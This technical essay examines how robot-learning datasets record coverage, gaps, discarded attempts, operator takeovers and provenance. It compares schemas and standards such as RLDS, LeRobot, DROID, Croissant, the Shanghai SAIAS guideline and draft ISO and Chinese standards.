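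Any such count assumes that the robot should behave the same way, or at least fail in the same way, in two situations that count as the same. Alexander and colleagues call this a uniformity hypothesis. A mug and a glass may share a combination called "drinking vessel", but the hypothesis fails if the camera can see the mug and not the glass.

There is little evidence so far that high situation coverage finds more faults. Proma and Alexander, in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, planted faults in a simulated car at a road junction, and their coverage-based test generation had no advantage over random generation. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) reports that randomly behaving agents can score highly on coverage because they do something different each time. A high coverage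 score therefore doesn't mean the situations are realistic.

*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) proposes a measure that also accounts for recovery. It treats a dataset as a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are transitions that at least one episode demonstrates. Coverage is the number of distinct arrows for a given amount of data. In a mug dataset, the states might be upright on the table, lying on its side, in the gripper and on the shelf. If some episodes start with the mug on its side and others with it upright, all four states can appear without any example of the robot standing a fallen mug up. The count depends on how finely someone divides the states, and it doesn't show whether a missing transition is dangerous.

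### Diversity entropy

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, avoid choosing factors altogether. They take the first, middle and last images of each episode and use CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to turn them into one list of numbers, $x_i$. Their diversity entropy for $n$ episodes is

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_\sigma(x_i,x_j)\right)$$

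where the similarity $K_\sigma$, if we scale it conveniently, is 1 for identical episodes and close to 0 for very different ones. If all the episodes are identical, the entropy is 0. If they are all very different, it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$. One way to read the score is to calculate $e^{\hat{H}}$, which is roughly the number of distinct episodes.

Xiao and colleagues scored the diversity of 21 datasets and concluded that the number of episodes, $n$, does not fully determine diversity. But in 18 of the datasets the score is within 0.1 of $\ln n$, which suggests that the number of episodes very nearly determines the score. Austin BUDS, for example, has 50 episodes and a score of 3.912, which is $\ln 50$ to three decimal places. The similarity function was probably so narrow that it treated almost every episode as unique.

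NYU Door Opening was the one clearly repetitive dataset by this measure. It has 435 episodes, but its score corresponds to about 194 distinct ones. BridgeData and TACO Play also scored noticeably below their maximums, although TACO Play's score matches RoboTurk's to four decimal places and may be a copying error.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a learnability score, which predicts how much a dataset will improve a policy. They tested it on a real arm with two sets of 50 demonstrations of picking up a cube. The first set, with the cube placed across the whole workspace, raised success by 26 percentage points. The second, with the cube placed within a small area, raised it by 18. The demonstrations in the second set were also more hesitant, so coverage alone may not explain the difference.

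Neither score can show what is missing from the dataset, because neither uses a reference domain. Diversity entropy can also miss events that are in the data. In a 15-second episode, the three images come from about 0, 7.5 and 15 seconds, so someone could reach across the table between seconds 3 and 6 without changing the score. The entropy is best suited to finding near-duplicates, ideally with a wider similarity function.

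### Writing an entry in a gap list

Coverage percentages don't tell an engineer what to do about a gap, so the provenance record should also include a gap list. Here are two entries for the expanded laboratory:

| Field | Hand near the arm in near darkness | Person behind the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Someone within reach in near darkness, with any body, gripper or object | Someone standing behind the arm's base |
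| Evidence that it is missing | No episodes in any of the 72 combinations; a reviewer also watched 200 videos to check the labels | No sensor covers the area, so the number of such events is unknown |
| Reason | Nobody scheduled evening sessions with a second person | Both cameras face the table |
| Severity if met in use | High: the arm could hit a hand that the camera barely shows | High: the elbow could hit someone whom the policy cannot see |
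| Decision | Record at reduced speed; block use in near darkness until tests at normal speed are complete | Fit a floor scanner; mark the area as unobserved in all existing episodes |
| Owner | Head of data collection | Safety engineer |
| Date | 1 December 2026; review on 1 March 2027 | 1 December 2026; review on 15 January 2027 |

The evidence field matters because an event can occur in a video without being labelled. If the reviewer finds hands in 3 of the 200 videos labelled "nobody", the labels need correcting before anyone trusts the count.

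Severity describes what could happen if the robot meets the condition, regardless of how likely that is. The owner should have the authority to carry out the decision. An entry such as "collect more data", with no owner or review date, could go unaddressed for years.

A laboratory can group its 780 empty combinations by shared condition, starting with the most severe, instead of writing an entry for each. The entry on near darkness, for example, covers 72 of them.

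### The counts to publish with it

Readers also need to know how many attempts went into the dataset. Selection by success can hide how often things go wrong, and it can also make a difficult condition look like one that nobody tried. The laboratory's counts might look like this:

| Count | Whole dataset | Someone within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts started | 18,400 | 600 |
| Aborted before the end | 900 | 210 |
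| Discarded after inspection | 2,500 | 140 |
| Released | 15,000 | 250 |

The dataset is missing 18% of the laboratory's attempts overall, and 58% of those made with someone within the robot's reach, mostly because operators stopped them early. The 250 released episodes therefore overrepresent calmer attempts, and collecting more under the same rules would probably produce the same bias.

The record should break discards down by reason, for example 1,100 for dropped objects, 600 for unintended contact, 500 for sensor or file faults and 300 for everything else. It should report interventions alongside the number of autonomous attempts, because 640 takeovers could be alarming in 700 attempts but excellent in 70,000. Breaking all these counts down by level, rather than by combination, is a reasonable minimum, since many of the 1,080 combinations would have too few attempts for a meaningful rate.

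### The composition of Open-H-Embodiment

Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, give an unusually complete account of what a large robot dataset contains. They pooled 119 medical robotics datasets from about 50 institutions, with 780 hours of video and recorded motion from 20 robot platforms. They break down the hours by type of robot and by how realistic the setting was:

| Breakdown | Category | Hours | Datasets |
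|---|---|---|---|
| Robot type | Surgical robots | 618 | 76 |
| | Simulated robots | 86 | 21 |
| | Adapted industrial arms | 45 | 12 |
| | Flexible endoscope robots | 30 | 8 |
| | Manual instruments | 1 | 2 |
| Realism | Procedures on patients | 499 | 11 |
| | Benchtop models | 119 | 57 |
| | Simulation | 84 | 18 |
| | Tissue outside the body | 75 | 27 |
| | Living tissue, outside clinical procedures | 3 | 6 |

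Of the 499 clinical hours, 489 come from one surgical robot, the Versius made by CMR Surgical. The full inventory lists less than 10 hours of clinical recordings from four other platforms combined, and none from the remaining 15. Anyone developing a policy for one of those 15 has no clinical data for that robot, even though clinical procedures make up 64% of the dataset.

There are 86 hours from simulated robots but only 84 hours of simulation because three ultrasound datasets list a simulated arm in a benchtop setting. Readers can resolve this small discrepancy only because Nelson and colleagues published an inventory with one row for each dataset.

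Nelson and colleagues state that the collection consists mostly of successful demonstrations, and they recommend collecting failures in future. Three of the 119 datasets have names that refer to failure or recovery, and together they last about an hour. Two come from a simulator and the third from a benchtop model. Other datasets include some recoveries. The clinical recordings may contain unlabelled failures, so the number of failures on patients is unknown.

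A composition report describes the dataset, but a model may be trained on a different mixture. To train their surgical policy, Nelson and colleagues used only the 601 hours of real surgical tasks and limited the main Versius collection to 20% of the training steps. For a model that generates surgical video, the same collection made up half of the training. A list of coverage gaps for either model should start from the mixture used to train it.

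### Repeated scenes in Chinese training centres

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a government research institute, surveyed the centres where Chinese companies collect robot data in 具身智能训练场研究报告 ("Research report on embodied intelligence training grounds"). More than 70 centres had opened by the end of June 2026, and another 46 were under construction or planned. CAICT expects the open centres to produce on the order of ten million hours of data in 2026.

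According to CAICT, the centres concentrate on a few tasks that are easy to collect, display and standardise. In household scenes, operators repeatedly fold clothes and towels and tidy tables, while tasks such as pulling tangled wet laundry out of a washing machine and hanging it up remain largely unrecorded. Even the table-tidying data often include only a few kinds of table, sets of objects and layouts. Many centres would therefore count "household" as covered, but combining their data would add many hours and few new combinations of task, objects and layout.

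Coverage is also uneven across industries. Among centres that disclosed their scenes, 86% have industrial ones and about 25% have emergency or other specialised scenes, such as mines and power stations. CAICT says the second figure is low partly because such data are dangerous to collect and the scenes are hard to recreate. This leaves the least data for settings where a failure could be especially serious.

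CAICT also reports that each centre largely sets its own rules on whether to keep failed attempts and how to mark abnormal data, so discard counts from two centres are comparable only if both publish their rules. The report's criticism of repetitive data is a judgement based on interviews and questionnaires, because the report doesn't measure how much of the data is repetitive. The criticism is more credible because companies that run such centres contributed to the report.

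### Objections to gap lists

A gap list can be complete only for the factors that somebody declared, because nobody can list everything missing from an open world. But Alexander and colleagues point out that anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it covers an adequate range of situations. The same goes for a company that calls its training data sufficient for use in homes. A declared domain at least gives critics something specific to dispute, such as the absence of pets. Conditions outside the domain should count as unsupported rather than probably fine.

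Box-ticking is a more serious worry. The mug laboratory could record one easy episode for each of its 780 empty combinations and claim 100% coverage. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that people can become obsessed with coverage metrics at the expense of experience and judgement, and that an assortment of undemanding tests can satisfy those metrics. Setting the minimum $m(c)$ well above one helps, as does requiring episodes from several days and operators. Someone other than the owner should also watch a sample of the recordings before a high-severity entry is closed. None of this prevents box-ticking completely, but a reader can challenge a bad entry more easily than a claim of diversity.

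Companies also have reasons to keep the gaps in their data private. If a robot injures someone under conditions its maker had listed as a severe gap, the list could be used as evidence against the company. Competitors might also learn from the list which tasks the company is preparing for. CAICT found that companies already hesitate to share data because their collection methods are part of their competitive advantage.

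Recording a gap creates legal risk, especially for a company that records a severe one and then does nothing about it. But leaving the gap out doesn't make the robot safer, and some developers will have a legal duty to look for gaps anyway. Showing counts and gaps should also make it easier for a seller to justify its price, since CAICT reports that buyers can't check the quality of robot data before they pay for it.

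A reasonable compromise is to publish the reference domain, the counts by level and every high-severity gap that affects users, and to share the full list of gaps with customers and assessors under a confidentiality agreement. The owners' names and the collection plans can stay private, but a customer who intends to run the arm at night needs to know that the dataset has no recordings of a hand near the arm in the dark.

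## What current formats and standards ask for

A dataset needs to include a list of coverage gaps, the arm's serial number and a log of takeovers. The easiest way to get laboratories to include them would be to require them in existing formats and standards. Most formats have room for this information, but few require it.

The table below compares six schemas. Two are file formats: *RLDS* (2021), which O'Neill and colleagues used for Open X-Embodiment, and the current LeRobot format, described in Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*. The third is the metadata that the DROID team saved with each episode. Datasheets and Croissant are ways to document any machine-learning dataset. The last is *Construction Guidelines for Corpus of Embodied Intelligence* (2024), from Shanghai's AI industry association (SAIAS).

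"Required" means a dataset must have the field to conform. "Optional" means the schema names the field but doesn't require it. "Could add" means the schema doesn't name the field, but a laboratory could add its own. DROID's fields describe a single dataset, so they are marked "included".

| Schema | Body | Sensing | Control source | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLDS* | Could add | Required: observations. Could add: calibration | Could add | Could add |
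| LeRobot v3.0 | Optional: robot type. Could add: the individual arm | Required: stream names, shapes, frame rate. Could add: calibration | Could add | Could add |
| DROID's metadata | Included: robot serial number | Included: camera serial numbers and extrinsics | Included: operator. Could add: source at each step | Included: success label. Could add: gaps |
| Datasheet | Question about equipment | Question about equipment and its validation | Question about who collected the data | Questions about missing data and sampling |
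| Croissant | Could add | Optional: description of each data field | Optional: description of the collection process | Optional: missing data and limitations |
| SAIAS | Required: hardware configuration. Optional: maker and model | Required: serial numbers, rates, calibration | Could add | Could add |

None of the six requires the control source at each step or a list of gaps measured against a reference domain.

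### A takeover in RLDS and LeRobot

In RLDS, each step of an episode holds an observation, an action, a reward and a discount, which sets how much later rewards count. Flags mark the first and last steps and any terminal state. The format is meant to let many algorithms use the same dataset, whether they read single steps or whole episodes, so its fields are mostly those that a training program needs.

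Google Research's *RLDS* (2021) allows recordings from any kind of agent and custom metadata on each step or episode, so the laboratory could add a control-source field to every step. The file is still valid without this field, but the 120 human steps then look the same as the other 1,680. Even if the laboratory adds the field, a program written for another laboratory's data won't be able to find it or interpret its values.

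Some teams have used this freedom to record calibration. TensorFlow's *io_ai_tech* describes a dataset in Open X-Embodiment that stores the right camera's intrinsics as nine numbers at every step. This field is one team's addition, so another RLDS dataset may lack it or use a different name.

LeRobot also lets users define their own columns. OpenTau, a compatible training library, creates default columns for the timestamp and for the frame, episode and task numbers. At one byte per step, a control-source column for 15,000 episodes of 450 steps would take up only 6.75 MB. The LeRobot format already has an optional file for subtasks, and it could similarly include an optional control-source column with an agreed name.

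The recording command in Hugging Face's LeRobot example includes an identifier for the follower arm and another for the leader arm, but the metadata that Hugging Face lists has no field for either. A sample LeRobot metadata file gives the robot type as "so_follower", which would be the same for every arm of that type. If the recording program saved both identifiers automatically, a reader could tell two arms apart without extra work for the operator, provided each arm had its own identifier.

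Even when a standard defines a field, people may not fill it in. The Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards*, for a collection of reinforcement-learning datasets, has a field for the expert policy that produced the data, but it requires only the dataset's identifier, the number of episodes and the number of steps. Software counts the episodes and steps, so a person has to supply only the identifier.

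### What one large collection managed to record

DROID shows that many laboratories can agree on much more than this. In an example from Daft, a data-processing library, each DROID episode has columns for the laboratory, building, date, scene and task. Other columns hold the serial numbers of the robot and camera, the camera's extrinsics, the user and whether the attempt succeeded.

DROID's episodes are human demonstrations, so one statement for the whole dataset is enough to record that a person controlled the robot. A laboratory that used DROID's columns for a policy's attempts would need to add what was controlling the robot at each step. It should also put a pseudonym in the user column.

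These fields are useful only if they stay connected to the training files. According to DROID's *Exploring the Dataset*, the metadata of every RLDS episode includes a path to the original recording folder. Users can match that path to a separate file of camera corrections or instructions through the episode's identifier. This is a good arrangement because the team can correct the camera extrinsics without rebuilding the whole dataset, but it fails if a later conversion drops the path.

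DROID's folder structure also separates successes from other attempts, and its example code for finding episode identifiers searches only the success folders. Someone who copied that code to list all episodes would accidentally leave out the failures.

### General documents cover more of the questions

The datasheet template that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 is less precise about robots but broader. Its questions cover the equipment or procedures used to collect the data, how the team validated them, who took part in the collection and how they were paid, what information is missing and why, and whether the team saved the raw data.

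One datasheet question is close to a request for a reference domain. If the dataset is a sample from a larger set, the team should describe that set and how it chose the sample. The expanded mug laboratory could answer that it released 15,000 of 18,400 attempts and explain what happened to the other 3,400. It could also answer that it sampled "household tasks", which would be almost useless. Datasheets are free text, so a program can't easily tell the two answers apart or check either against the files.

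Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Its required fields include the dataset's name, description, licence, creator and publication date. The creator is normally an organisation or team, so this field doesn't identify the person who controlled the robot arm. Croissant can also describe the files and the columns inside them, and an optional extension for responsible AI has fields for the collection process, missing data, known biases and limitations. A robot laboratory could list its coverage gaps there, but only as a description of the whole dataset.

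Metadata standards from other disciplines have a similar limitation. *Curate, Connect, Inquire* (Zhou, Modak and colleagues, 2025) describes publishing robot datasets through a university repository that used a social-science standard. The standard worked well for describing human participants but had no elements for a robot's technical provenance, so the researchers had to add their own report template with fields for the robot's model, sensors and control.

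### The Shanghai guideline

SAIAS has much more to offer on sensors. Its document is a group standard, meaning that an industry association issued it and companies can choose whether to follow it. The revised text distinguishes requirements from recommendations by its choice of verbs:

| Status | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | A label file and a hardware configuration; for sensors, the name, serial number, type, number, sampling rate, intrinsics and extrinsics |
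| Recommended | Timestamp and unique ID; the robot's maker, model, end effector and joint positions; the layout and location; the task instruction |
| Not named | The operator of an episode; the control source at each step; task failures, near misses and interventions; discarded attempts and gaps |

The hardware requirement is weak because it accepts either a short description or a kinematic file, so an entry such as "two arms with grippers" could satisfy it. The calibration recommendations are better: laboratories should tie the values to an individual robot, recalibrate regularly and check the result by projecting recorded data onto the images. Laboratories that do this can spare readers many of the problems that users found with DROID's extrinsics.

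The guideline covers operators at length, but as employees rather than as part of the data. They should be careful and responsible, fit the equipment physically, learn the whole collection procedure and sign a confidentiality agreement. Delay between the operator and the robot should not exceed 200 ms over a cable. SAIAS describes teleoperation as capturing the operator's decisions and corrections, but the guideline has no field that links an operator to an episode or marks when a correction began.

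SAIAS treats failures similarly. Its recommended robot data include fault codes, which could show that a motor overheated but not that a healthy arm dropped a mug. It recommends simulation for rare and extreme situations. For real recordings, it calls for removing data that teams can't use, including data that don't meet "business requirements". A laboratory could easily put failed attempts in that category, and SAIAS doesn't require laboratories to count what they remove.

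Following the guideline could even create coverage gaps. Its list of unsuitable laser scans includes those severely affected by rain, snow or fog, and those with strong glare or heavy obstruction. Excluding them makes sense for producing clean 3D shapes, but a robot may have to work in those conditions. Elsewhere, SAIAS lists eight kinds of weather and six kinds of lighting as video labels, which would be a good start for a reference domain if laboratories also had to publish counts for each.

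Some of the technical text needs correction before anyone treats it as a specification. One passage gives the length of a frame at 30 frames per second as 100 ms instead of about 33 ms. Another recommends a limit in millimetres for errors in joint angles. An annex is much more useful, suggesting a maximum time difference of 20 ms between sensors, which corresponds to 4 cm of movement at a closing speed of 2 m/s.

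The definition of the robot's coordinate frame puts the origin at the centre of its front or rear axle. The example commands include steering and braking, so the drafters probably adapted this part from standards for self-driving cars. An arm bolted to a table has no axle, so its laboratory would have to define the origin before a reader could interpret the arm's actions.

SAIAS also forbids renaming datasets after submission, because that would make the data untraceable. Relying on names is risky, though. The guideline recommends support for LeRobot, and converting from LeRobot's older format to version 3.0 replaces separate episode files with shared files that have new names. An identifier stored inside the data would survive the conversion.

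The revised text still has the number and dates of the November 2024 edition, and its list of drafters is blank, so it may be a draft. A laboratory that claims to follow the guideline should state which text it used.

### The draft ISO standard and its working group's ideas

ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026), an international standard still in preparation, had reached the committee-draft stage by 30 June 2026. At this stage, national standards bodies study the text and vote on it. The draft still has to go through the enquiry and approval stages before publication.

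The scope covers a dataset's life from planning to decommissioning, with requirements for quality, security and privacy. It applies to training, validation and test data for humanoids that walk or roll, in industry, services or medicine. A single tabletop arm would fall outside it, although a laboratory could still use the same fields. The published scope doesn't list those fields.

Liu and colleagues, who are helping to draft it, have published their own proposal for what such a standard should contain. It shouldn't be read as the text of the draft. They propose three kinds of record:

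| Record | What it would include |
|---|---|
| Episode schema | Robot, scene, task, data streams, execution, labels and outcome |
| Physical-coherence record | Clocks, timestamp rules, synchronisation, calibration, kinematics, units and coordinate transformations |
| Lifecycle record | Purpose, collection method, processing, versions, scenario coverage, known limitations, failure information and retirement |

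Together, these would answer most questions about the body and sensors and provide a dedicated place to record coverage gaps. The physical-coherence record is particularly helpful because it would let laboratories use different clocks and coordinate frames, as long as each stated which ones it used so that readers could check the data.

The proposal adds separate profiles for manipulation, locomotion, human-robot interaction and decision making. Each profile would define where an episode starts and ends, which data it needs, how to name its events, how precise its timing must be, and how to describe outcomes and failures. The manipulation profile would cover contacts, changes in the object's state and recovery, and the locomotion profile would cover terrain, foot contact and falls for walking robots.

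Control source fits this structure awkwardly. The lifecycle record includes the collection method for the dataset as a whole, not for each step. Liu and colleagues list human intervention under decision making, not under manipulation. If a committee adopted that division literally, the mug laboratory could follow the manipulation profile and describe the recovery in detail without stating that a person performed it. Control source matters for every kind of robot task, so moving it into the common part would solve the problem.

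### China's newer standards and what buyers want

In September 2026, China's National Data Administration announced that it would develop standards for embodied data, the usual term in China for data from robots and other physical AI systems. Seven companies had asked the agency for common standards shortly before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026).

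*从“采得多”到“用得上”* (摩根商研所, 2026), an opinion column on the technology site DoNews, describes two further steps in November. YD/T 6771-2026, an industry standard on the quality of embodied datasets and how to evaluate it, took effect on 1 November. CAICT led the drafting, with more than 40 organisations involved. On 10 November, the national committee for data standards set up a working group, WG7, to begin preliminary research on standards for embodied data.

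A quality standard could help buyers reject blurred video or badly synchronised streams, but it may not cover provenance. WG7 could cover both, and its work is early enough that adding a field should be easy.

Organisations already want some of these fields. *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, 2026), the city's third list that year of datasets that organisations want, has 16 entries on robots and world models. One entry, for first-person video of people handling objects, includes operator metadata and requirements for excluding recordings. Another, for robot grippers, includes error labels. Four of the 16 include labels for success or failure.

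The warehouse entry comes closest to what a safety assessor would want. The requested data include the distance between people and robots, safety-event labels and task outcomes. None of the other 15 entries mentions safety-event labels, but the entries are summaries, and buyers may ask for more in the full specifications.

These lists describe what buyers would like to receive but don't oblige anyone to collect it. They are some evidence that outcome and safety labels interest buyers as well as academics. A seller could keep near misses and use them as a selling point for the dataset instead of deleting them as poor demonstrations.

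### One common schema or a small core

The best argument for a single detailed schema is that people could compare datasets before using them. The DoNews column lists advertised prices of roughly 300 to 1,000 yuan per hour for real-robot data, and 100 to 300 yuan per hour for data collected with devices that need no robot. Without common fields, a buyer can't tell how much of the price difference comes from the equipment, the tasks or the amount of checking.

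Researchers have the same problem with free data. Zhou and colleagues searched the Zenodo repository for "Human Robot Interaction" and found 70 datasets that someone would have to examine one at a time. They judged that most lacked basic information, such as how the team had collected the data. Their shared data model lets users search for datasets that include a particular robot. However, the prototype held only seven datasets, all from one university, where curators could work with the people who had made them. Getting competing companies to describe their data in the same way is much harder.

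A detailed schema also has to fit many kinds of collection. The DoNews column cites a count of 70 data-collection companies, 43% of which use more than one method. The facts to record differ between teleoperated arms, handheld grippers and simulations. If a schema designed around teleoperation required a robot serial number, people with no robot would have to leave the field blank or make something up.

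A standard with a small core and extensions avoids much of this. Everyone would fill in the same few fields, and people working with touch sensors or walking robots would add their own. In RLDS, the core is too small and nobody coordinates the additions, so a program can load every dataset but can't compare facts that each laboratory stores under a different name or doesn't store at all.

When a new dataset needs an element that their template lacks, Zhou and colleagues first put it in an appendix. If the same element keeps appearing, they move it into the main template and the data model. A robot standard could handle additions the same way, using a public register of extensions. For example, several laboratories might record the temperature of a gripper's motor under one agreed name before anyone decides whether it belongs in the core standard.

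The choice also affects who makes money. The DoNews column argues that companies that help draft a standard can turn their own data format into the industry default, while others pay to convert. It predicts that firms that sell the same recordings repeatedly will benefit most. Lightwheel, one such company, reportedly resells some of its data more than ten times. A detailed schema based on the formats of large sellers would favour those sellers most. A small core would cost less to adopt, which would help university laboratories and makers of unusual robots.

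But a small core could also suit a company with something to hide, so the core's contents matter more than its length. If discard counts and takeovers are in an optional extension, the company can follow the standard without publishing either. Safety assessors and people who work near robots would then gain little from the standard.

A field should probably be in the core if it applies to almost every dataset and nobody can recover it reliably later. By that test, the core would include:

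- an identifier for the individual robot, and the meaning of each action number
- an identifier for each sensor, its position, and the date and error of its calibration
- the control source at every step
- the reference domain, the number of attempts started, and the number discarded for each reason

Each field should accept "none", "unknown" and "withheld" as different answers. Data collected with a handheld gripper involves no robot, the robot used for an old dataset may be unknown, and a company may refuse to name a prototype. A blank can't distinguish these cases. "Withheld" would also let laboratories protect operators or trade secrets without implying that the information doesn't exist.

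These fields don't need a new file format. RLDS and LeRobot could use the same names for them, Croissant could describe them to search tools, and W3C's PROV model could link them to the people and programs involved. The recording software could fill in some of them automatically, starting with the two arm identifiers that LeRobot users already type. The discard counts will take more effort because the software would have to keep a record of deleted attempts.

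## Keeping records accurate from collection to trained model

A laboratory with a good schema can still keep poor records. Busy operators skip fields or leave last week's value in place. A correct entry can become wrong within hours if someone changes the gripper and doesn't update the record. Format checks catch few of these errors. Months later, a conversion script may drop a correct entry.

### Ten months of tests and very few reports

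*Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) studies how Kelo, a small company, tested a mobile robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet light. The light is harmful to people, so the robot has to detect anyone nearby and switch off its lamps. Kelo's engineers had built a reporting tool to link test runs to requirements, risk analyses, software bugs and recordings.

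Over ten months, the tests produced 1,656 recordings. The test reports named 116 of them (7%), all in just six reports. The reports covered 238 runs, but only 117 of those runs matched a named recording.

Developers usually matched the other 93% of the recordings to reports by date and start time, and they renamed many files after the test case. Ortega and colleagues describe this manual matching as error-prone and laborious. The engineers had to type most of the data into the reporting tool, which took more time than a small team could spare, so they used it only occasionally. This is one company's experience, but most robotics laboratories also have little spare time.

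### RoboFACTS and the silent error

Lorite-Mora had similar trouble in a laboratory with a four-legged robot and small drones, and developed RoboFACTS in response. A researcher using it first declares which conditions an experiment will vary, such as the number of drones or the lighting, and lists the fields every trial must record. This list is called the contract. The software rejects any plan that varies a condition without recording it.

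Just before each trial, the software runs a set of checks called the gate. Scripts check what a computer can measure, such as the battery level and whether the motion-capture cameras can see every robot, and the operator confirms the rest. After the trial, more scripts check the recording, for example to see whether the drone left the ground. A trial counts as evidence only if it passes these checks and its record satisfies the contract.

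The aim is to prevent silent errors. If $\delta(t)$ stands for the declared conditions of trial $t$ and $\rho(t)$ for the real ones, a silent error is a trial that counts as evidence although

$$\rho(t) \neq \delta(t)$$

In one early trial, an emergency stop was still on, and the software recorded 48 seconds of a drone sitting on the ground. In the mug laboratory, an operator might select "daylight" at nine in the morning and never change it. The evening's episodes would then count towards daylight coverage.

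Lorite-Mora compared 174 recordings made before RoboFACTS began saving each trial's metadata with 87 made afterwards. The share with a complete record rose from 6.3% to 86.2%. A record counts as complete if it satisfies the contract or gives a reason for excluding the trial, so not every complete record describes a usable trial. The low score of the first 174 recordings is unsurprising because the contract didn't exist when they were made. The laboratory's working habits also improved over the same months, and the only user was one operator at one site, so the software's effect is probably smaller than the 80-point rise suggests.

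There is more direct evidence that the checks on recordings are useful. They rejected 10 trials in which the software had finished normally but the recording showed that a program had published nothing or run too slowly. In one group of 15 trials, counting every trial would have raised the drone's average position error from 71 to 76 mm.

Lorite-Mora also introduced six known faults into simulated flights. Three had working checks, and the gate blocked all 15 attempts with those faults. The check for a fourth fault, leftover simulator programs, only counted programs of each kind, so it missed the fault every time. A fifth fault had no check. The fourth and fifth faults produced silent errors in every attempt. Overall, the gate didn't reduce silent errors, because later checks would have caught the faults it stopped. In a follow-up, two new checks blocked all 15 attempts, but Lorite-Mora wrote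 them knowing what the faults were.

RoboFACTS checks the declared lighting against the brightness of a camera image. At first this didn't work, because the camera's automatic exposure made the room look almost the same with the lights on and off. The check worked only after Lorite-Mora set the camera to a fixed exposure.

Operator confirmations are weaker evidence than measurements because the gate records only that someone confirmed an item, not what they saw. Asking for a light-meter reading or a photo would give a later reader something to check. The list also has to suit the experiment. Lorite-Mora warns that operators who keep overriding failures they expect will eventually override a real one.

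### Asking questions of a lineage graph

When every record names the files, programs and people behind it, the records form a graph. Part of the graph for a mug policy might look like this, reading from the policy back to the robot:

```
policy 8
└─ generated by training run 31
   ├─ used training code, version 4.2
   └─ used dataset version 12
      ├─ derived from episode 112
      │  └─ derived from raw recording 112
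      │     └─ generated by attempt 112
      │        ├─ used calibration file 5
      │        └─ associated with arm A, operator 3, policy 7
      └─ derived from episode 113
         └─ ...
```

A program can also follow the links the other way, as in the earlier search for policies affected by a knocked camera.

Ortega and colleagues stored such a graph for the 4,000 simulated navigation runs described earlier, using PROV-O, a version of W3C's provenance model for linked data. Each file, run and program has its own web-style identifier, and each link is a short statement, such as "this recording was generated by that run". Users can search these statements with the query language SPARQL. One published query lists the input files behind every scenario, and another calculates each scenario's failure rate.

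Of the 290 failed runs, 80 came from eight configurations in which the simulator had placed the robot too close to a wall. Without those runs, 210 of 3,920 failed, or 5.4%. In two other configurations, the robot hit an obstacle in 19 of 20 runs although it had room to pass. Linking each run to its configuration lets users separate mistakes in the test setup from failures of the robot.

People typed in details such as authors and licences, and software collected most of the rest. Automatic collection is harder on a physical robot. Ortega and colleagues point out that some settings may be available only when the robot starts up, and that default values may not be written in any file. It would therefore make sense to save all settings, including defaults, at the start of every session. Even then, someone can swap a simple gripper without any program detecting it.

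### What each processing step can destroy

Suppose attempt 112 is the 60-second one in which operator 3 took over to level a tilting mug. Between the raw recording and the finished policy, it goes through six steps:

| Step | What happens | What it can destroy | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | A script copies chosen streams into a training format | Streams and fields that the script doesn't copy, such as the control source | Raw recording, script version, list of copied fields |
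| Resampling | 30 steps a second become 10 | Short events, exact takeover times | Original timestamps, a mark on repeated values |
| Filtering | A program removes unusual steps or the whole episode | The tilt, the takeover, evidence that the attempt happened | Identifier and reason for each removal |
| Relabelling | A model rewrites the instruction | The instruction that the operator followed | Both versions, and the name of the model |
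| Mixing | A script rescales the actions and adds other datasets | Physical units, dataset versions | Rescaling values, exact versions, sampling shares |
| Training | An algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters | The link between an episode and what the policy learned | Episode list, order of stages, code version, random seed |

Missing details can make whole episodes unusable at the conversion step. *ABot-M0* (2026) describes merging six public datasets, with more than seven million trajectories, and discarding about 16%. Some lacked parts of the action, and others had no record of how rotation was represented. *PDRVLA* rejects episodes if their units can't be recovered. Conversion can also damage good files, so *Phoenix* decodes every converted video in full and verifies its frame count, robot states and task boundaries. These checks would detect a truncated video, but probably not a takeover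 flag that the conversion script failed to copy.

Resampling can change the recorded motion. If each action moves the gripper 1 cm, three actions move it 3 cm. Keeping only every third action would reduce that to 1 cm, so the resampling script has to add the three displacements together. If the operator takes over partway through one of the new, longer steps, a single control-source label will be wrong for part of that step.

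A filtering program could remove the four-second takeover as irregular, leaving the mug tilted in one frame and upright in the next. *PDRVLA* handles bad frames better by keeping them in place and excluding them only from training, which preserves the timing.

*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes relabelling all long robot recordings by cutting them into short clips and having a language model write new instructions. This fixes missing and vague instructions. But if the recording of attempt 112 is split into "grasp the mug" and "place the mug", both clips need to keep the attempt's identifier, or nobody will know they came from the same attempt.

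Poor relabelling can leave data no better than before. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* describes an experiment that gave 30% of the episodes in a real-robot dataset wrong instructions and compared ways of correcting them. The best method proposed the right instruction for 97.9% of the errors it detected, and policy success rose from 62.5% to 77.5%. With another method, which was right 67.2% of the time, success fell to 60.0%, though this small drop may be chance because each policy had only 40 attempts. A laboratory that keeps the original instructions can undo a bad correction.

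Mixing usually involves rescaling. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes using quantiles from each dataset, which mark the values below which given shares of the data fall. One common formula is

$$a' = 2\,\frac{a - q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}} - 1$$

where $a$ is the original action and $a'$ the rescaled one. If the quantiles are −2 cm and 2 cm, a rescaled value of 0.5 means 1 cm. If an earlier filter removed the fastest episodes and the quantiles shrank to −1 cm and 1 cm, the same 0.5 means half a centimetre. Without the saved quantiles, nobody can tell which is right.

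A dataset's name doesn't identify its version. *AFUN* (2026) used DROID's corrected camera calibrations where they existed and the original ones elsewhere. Another team could also report training on DROID but use different camera positions for the same episodes.

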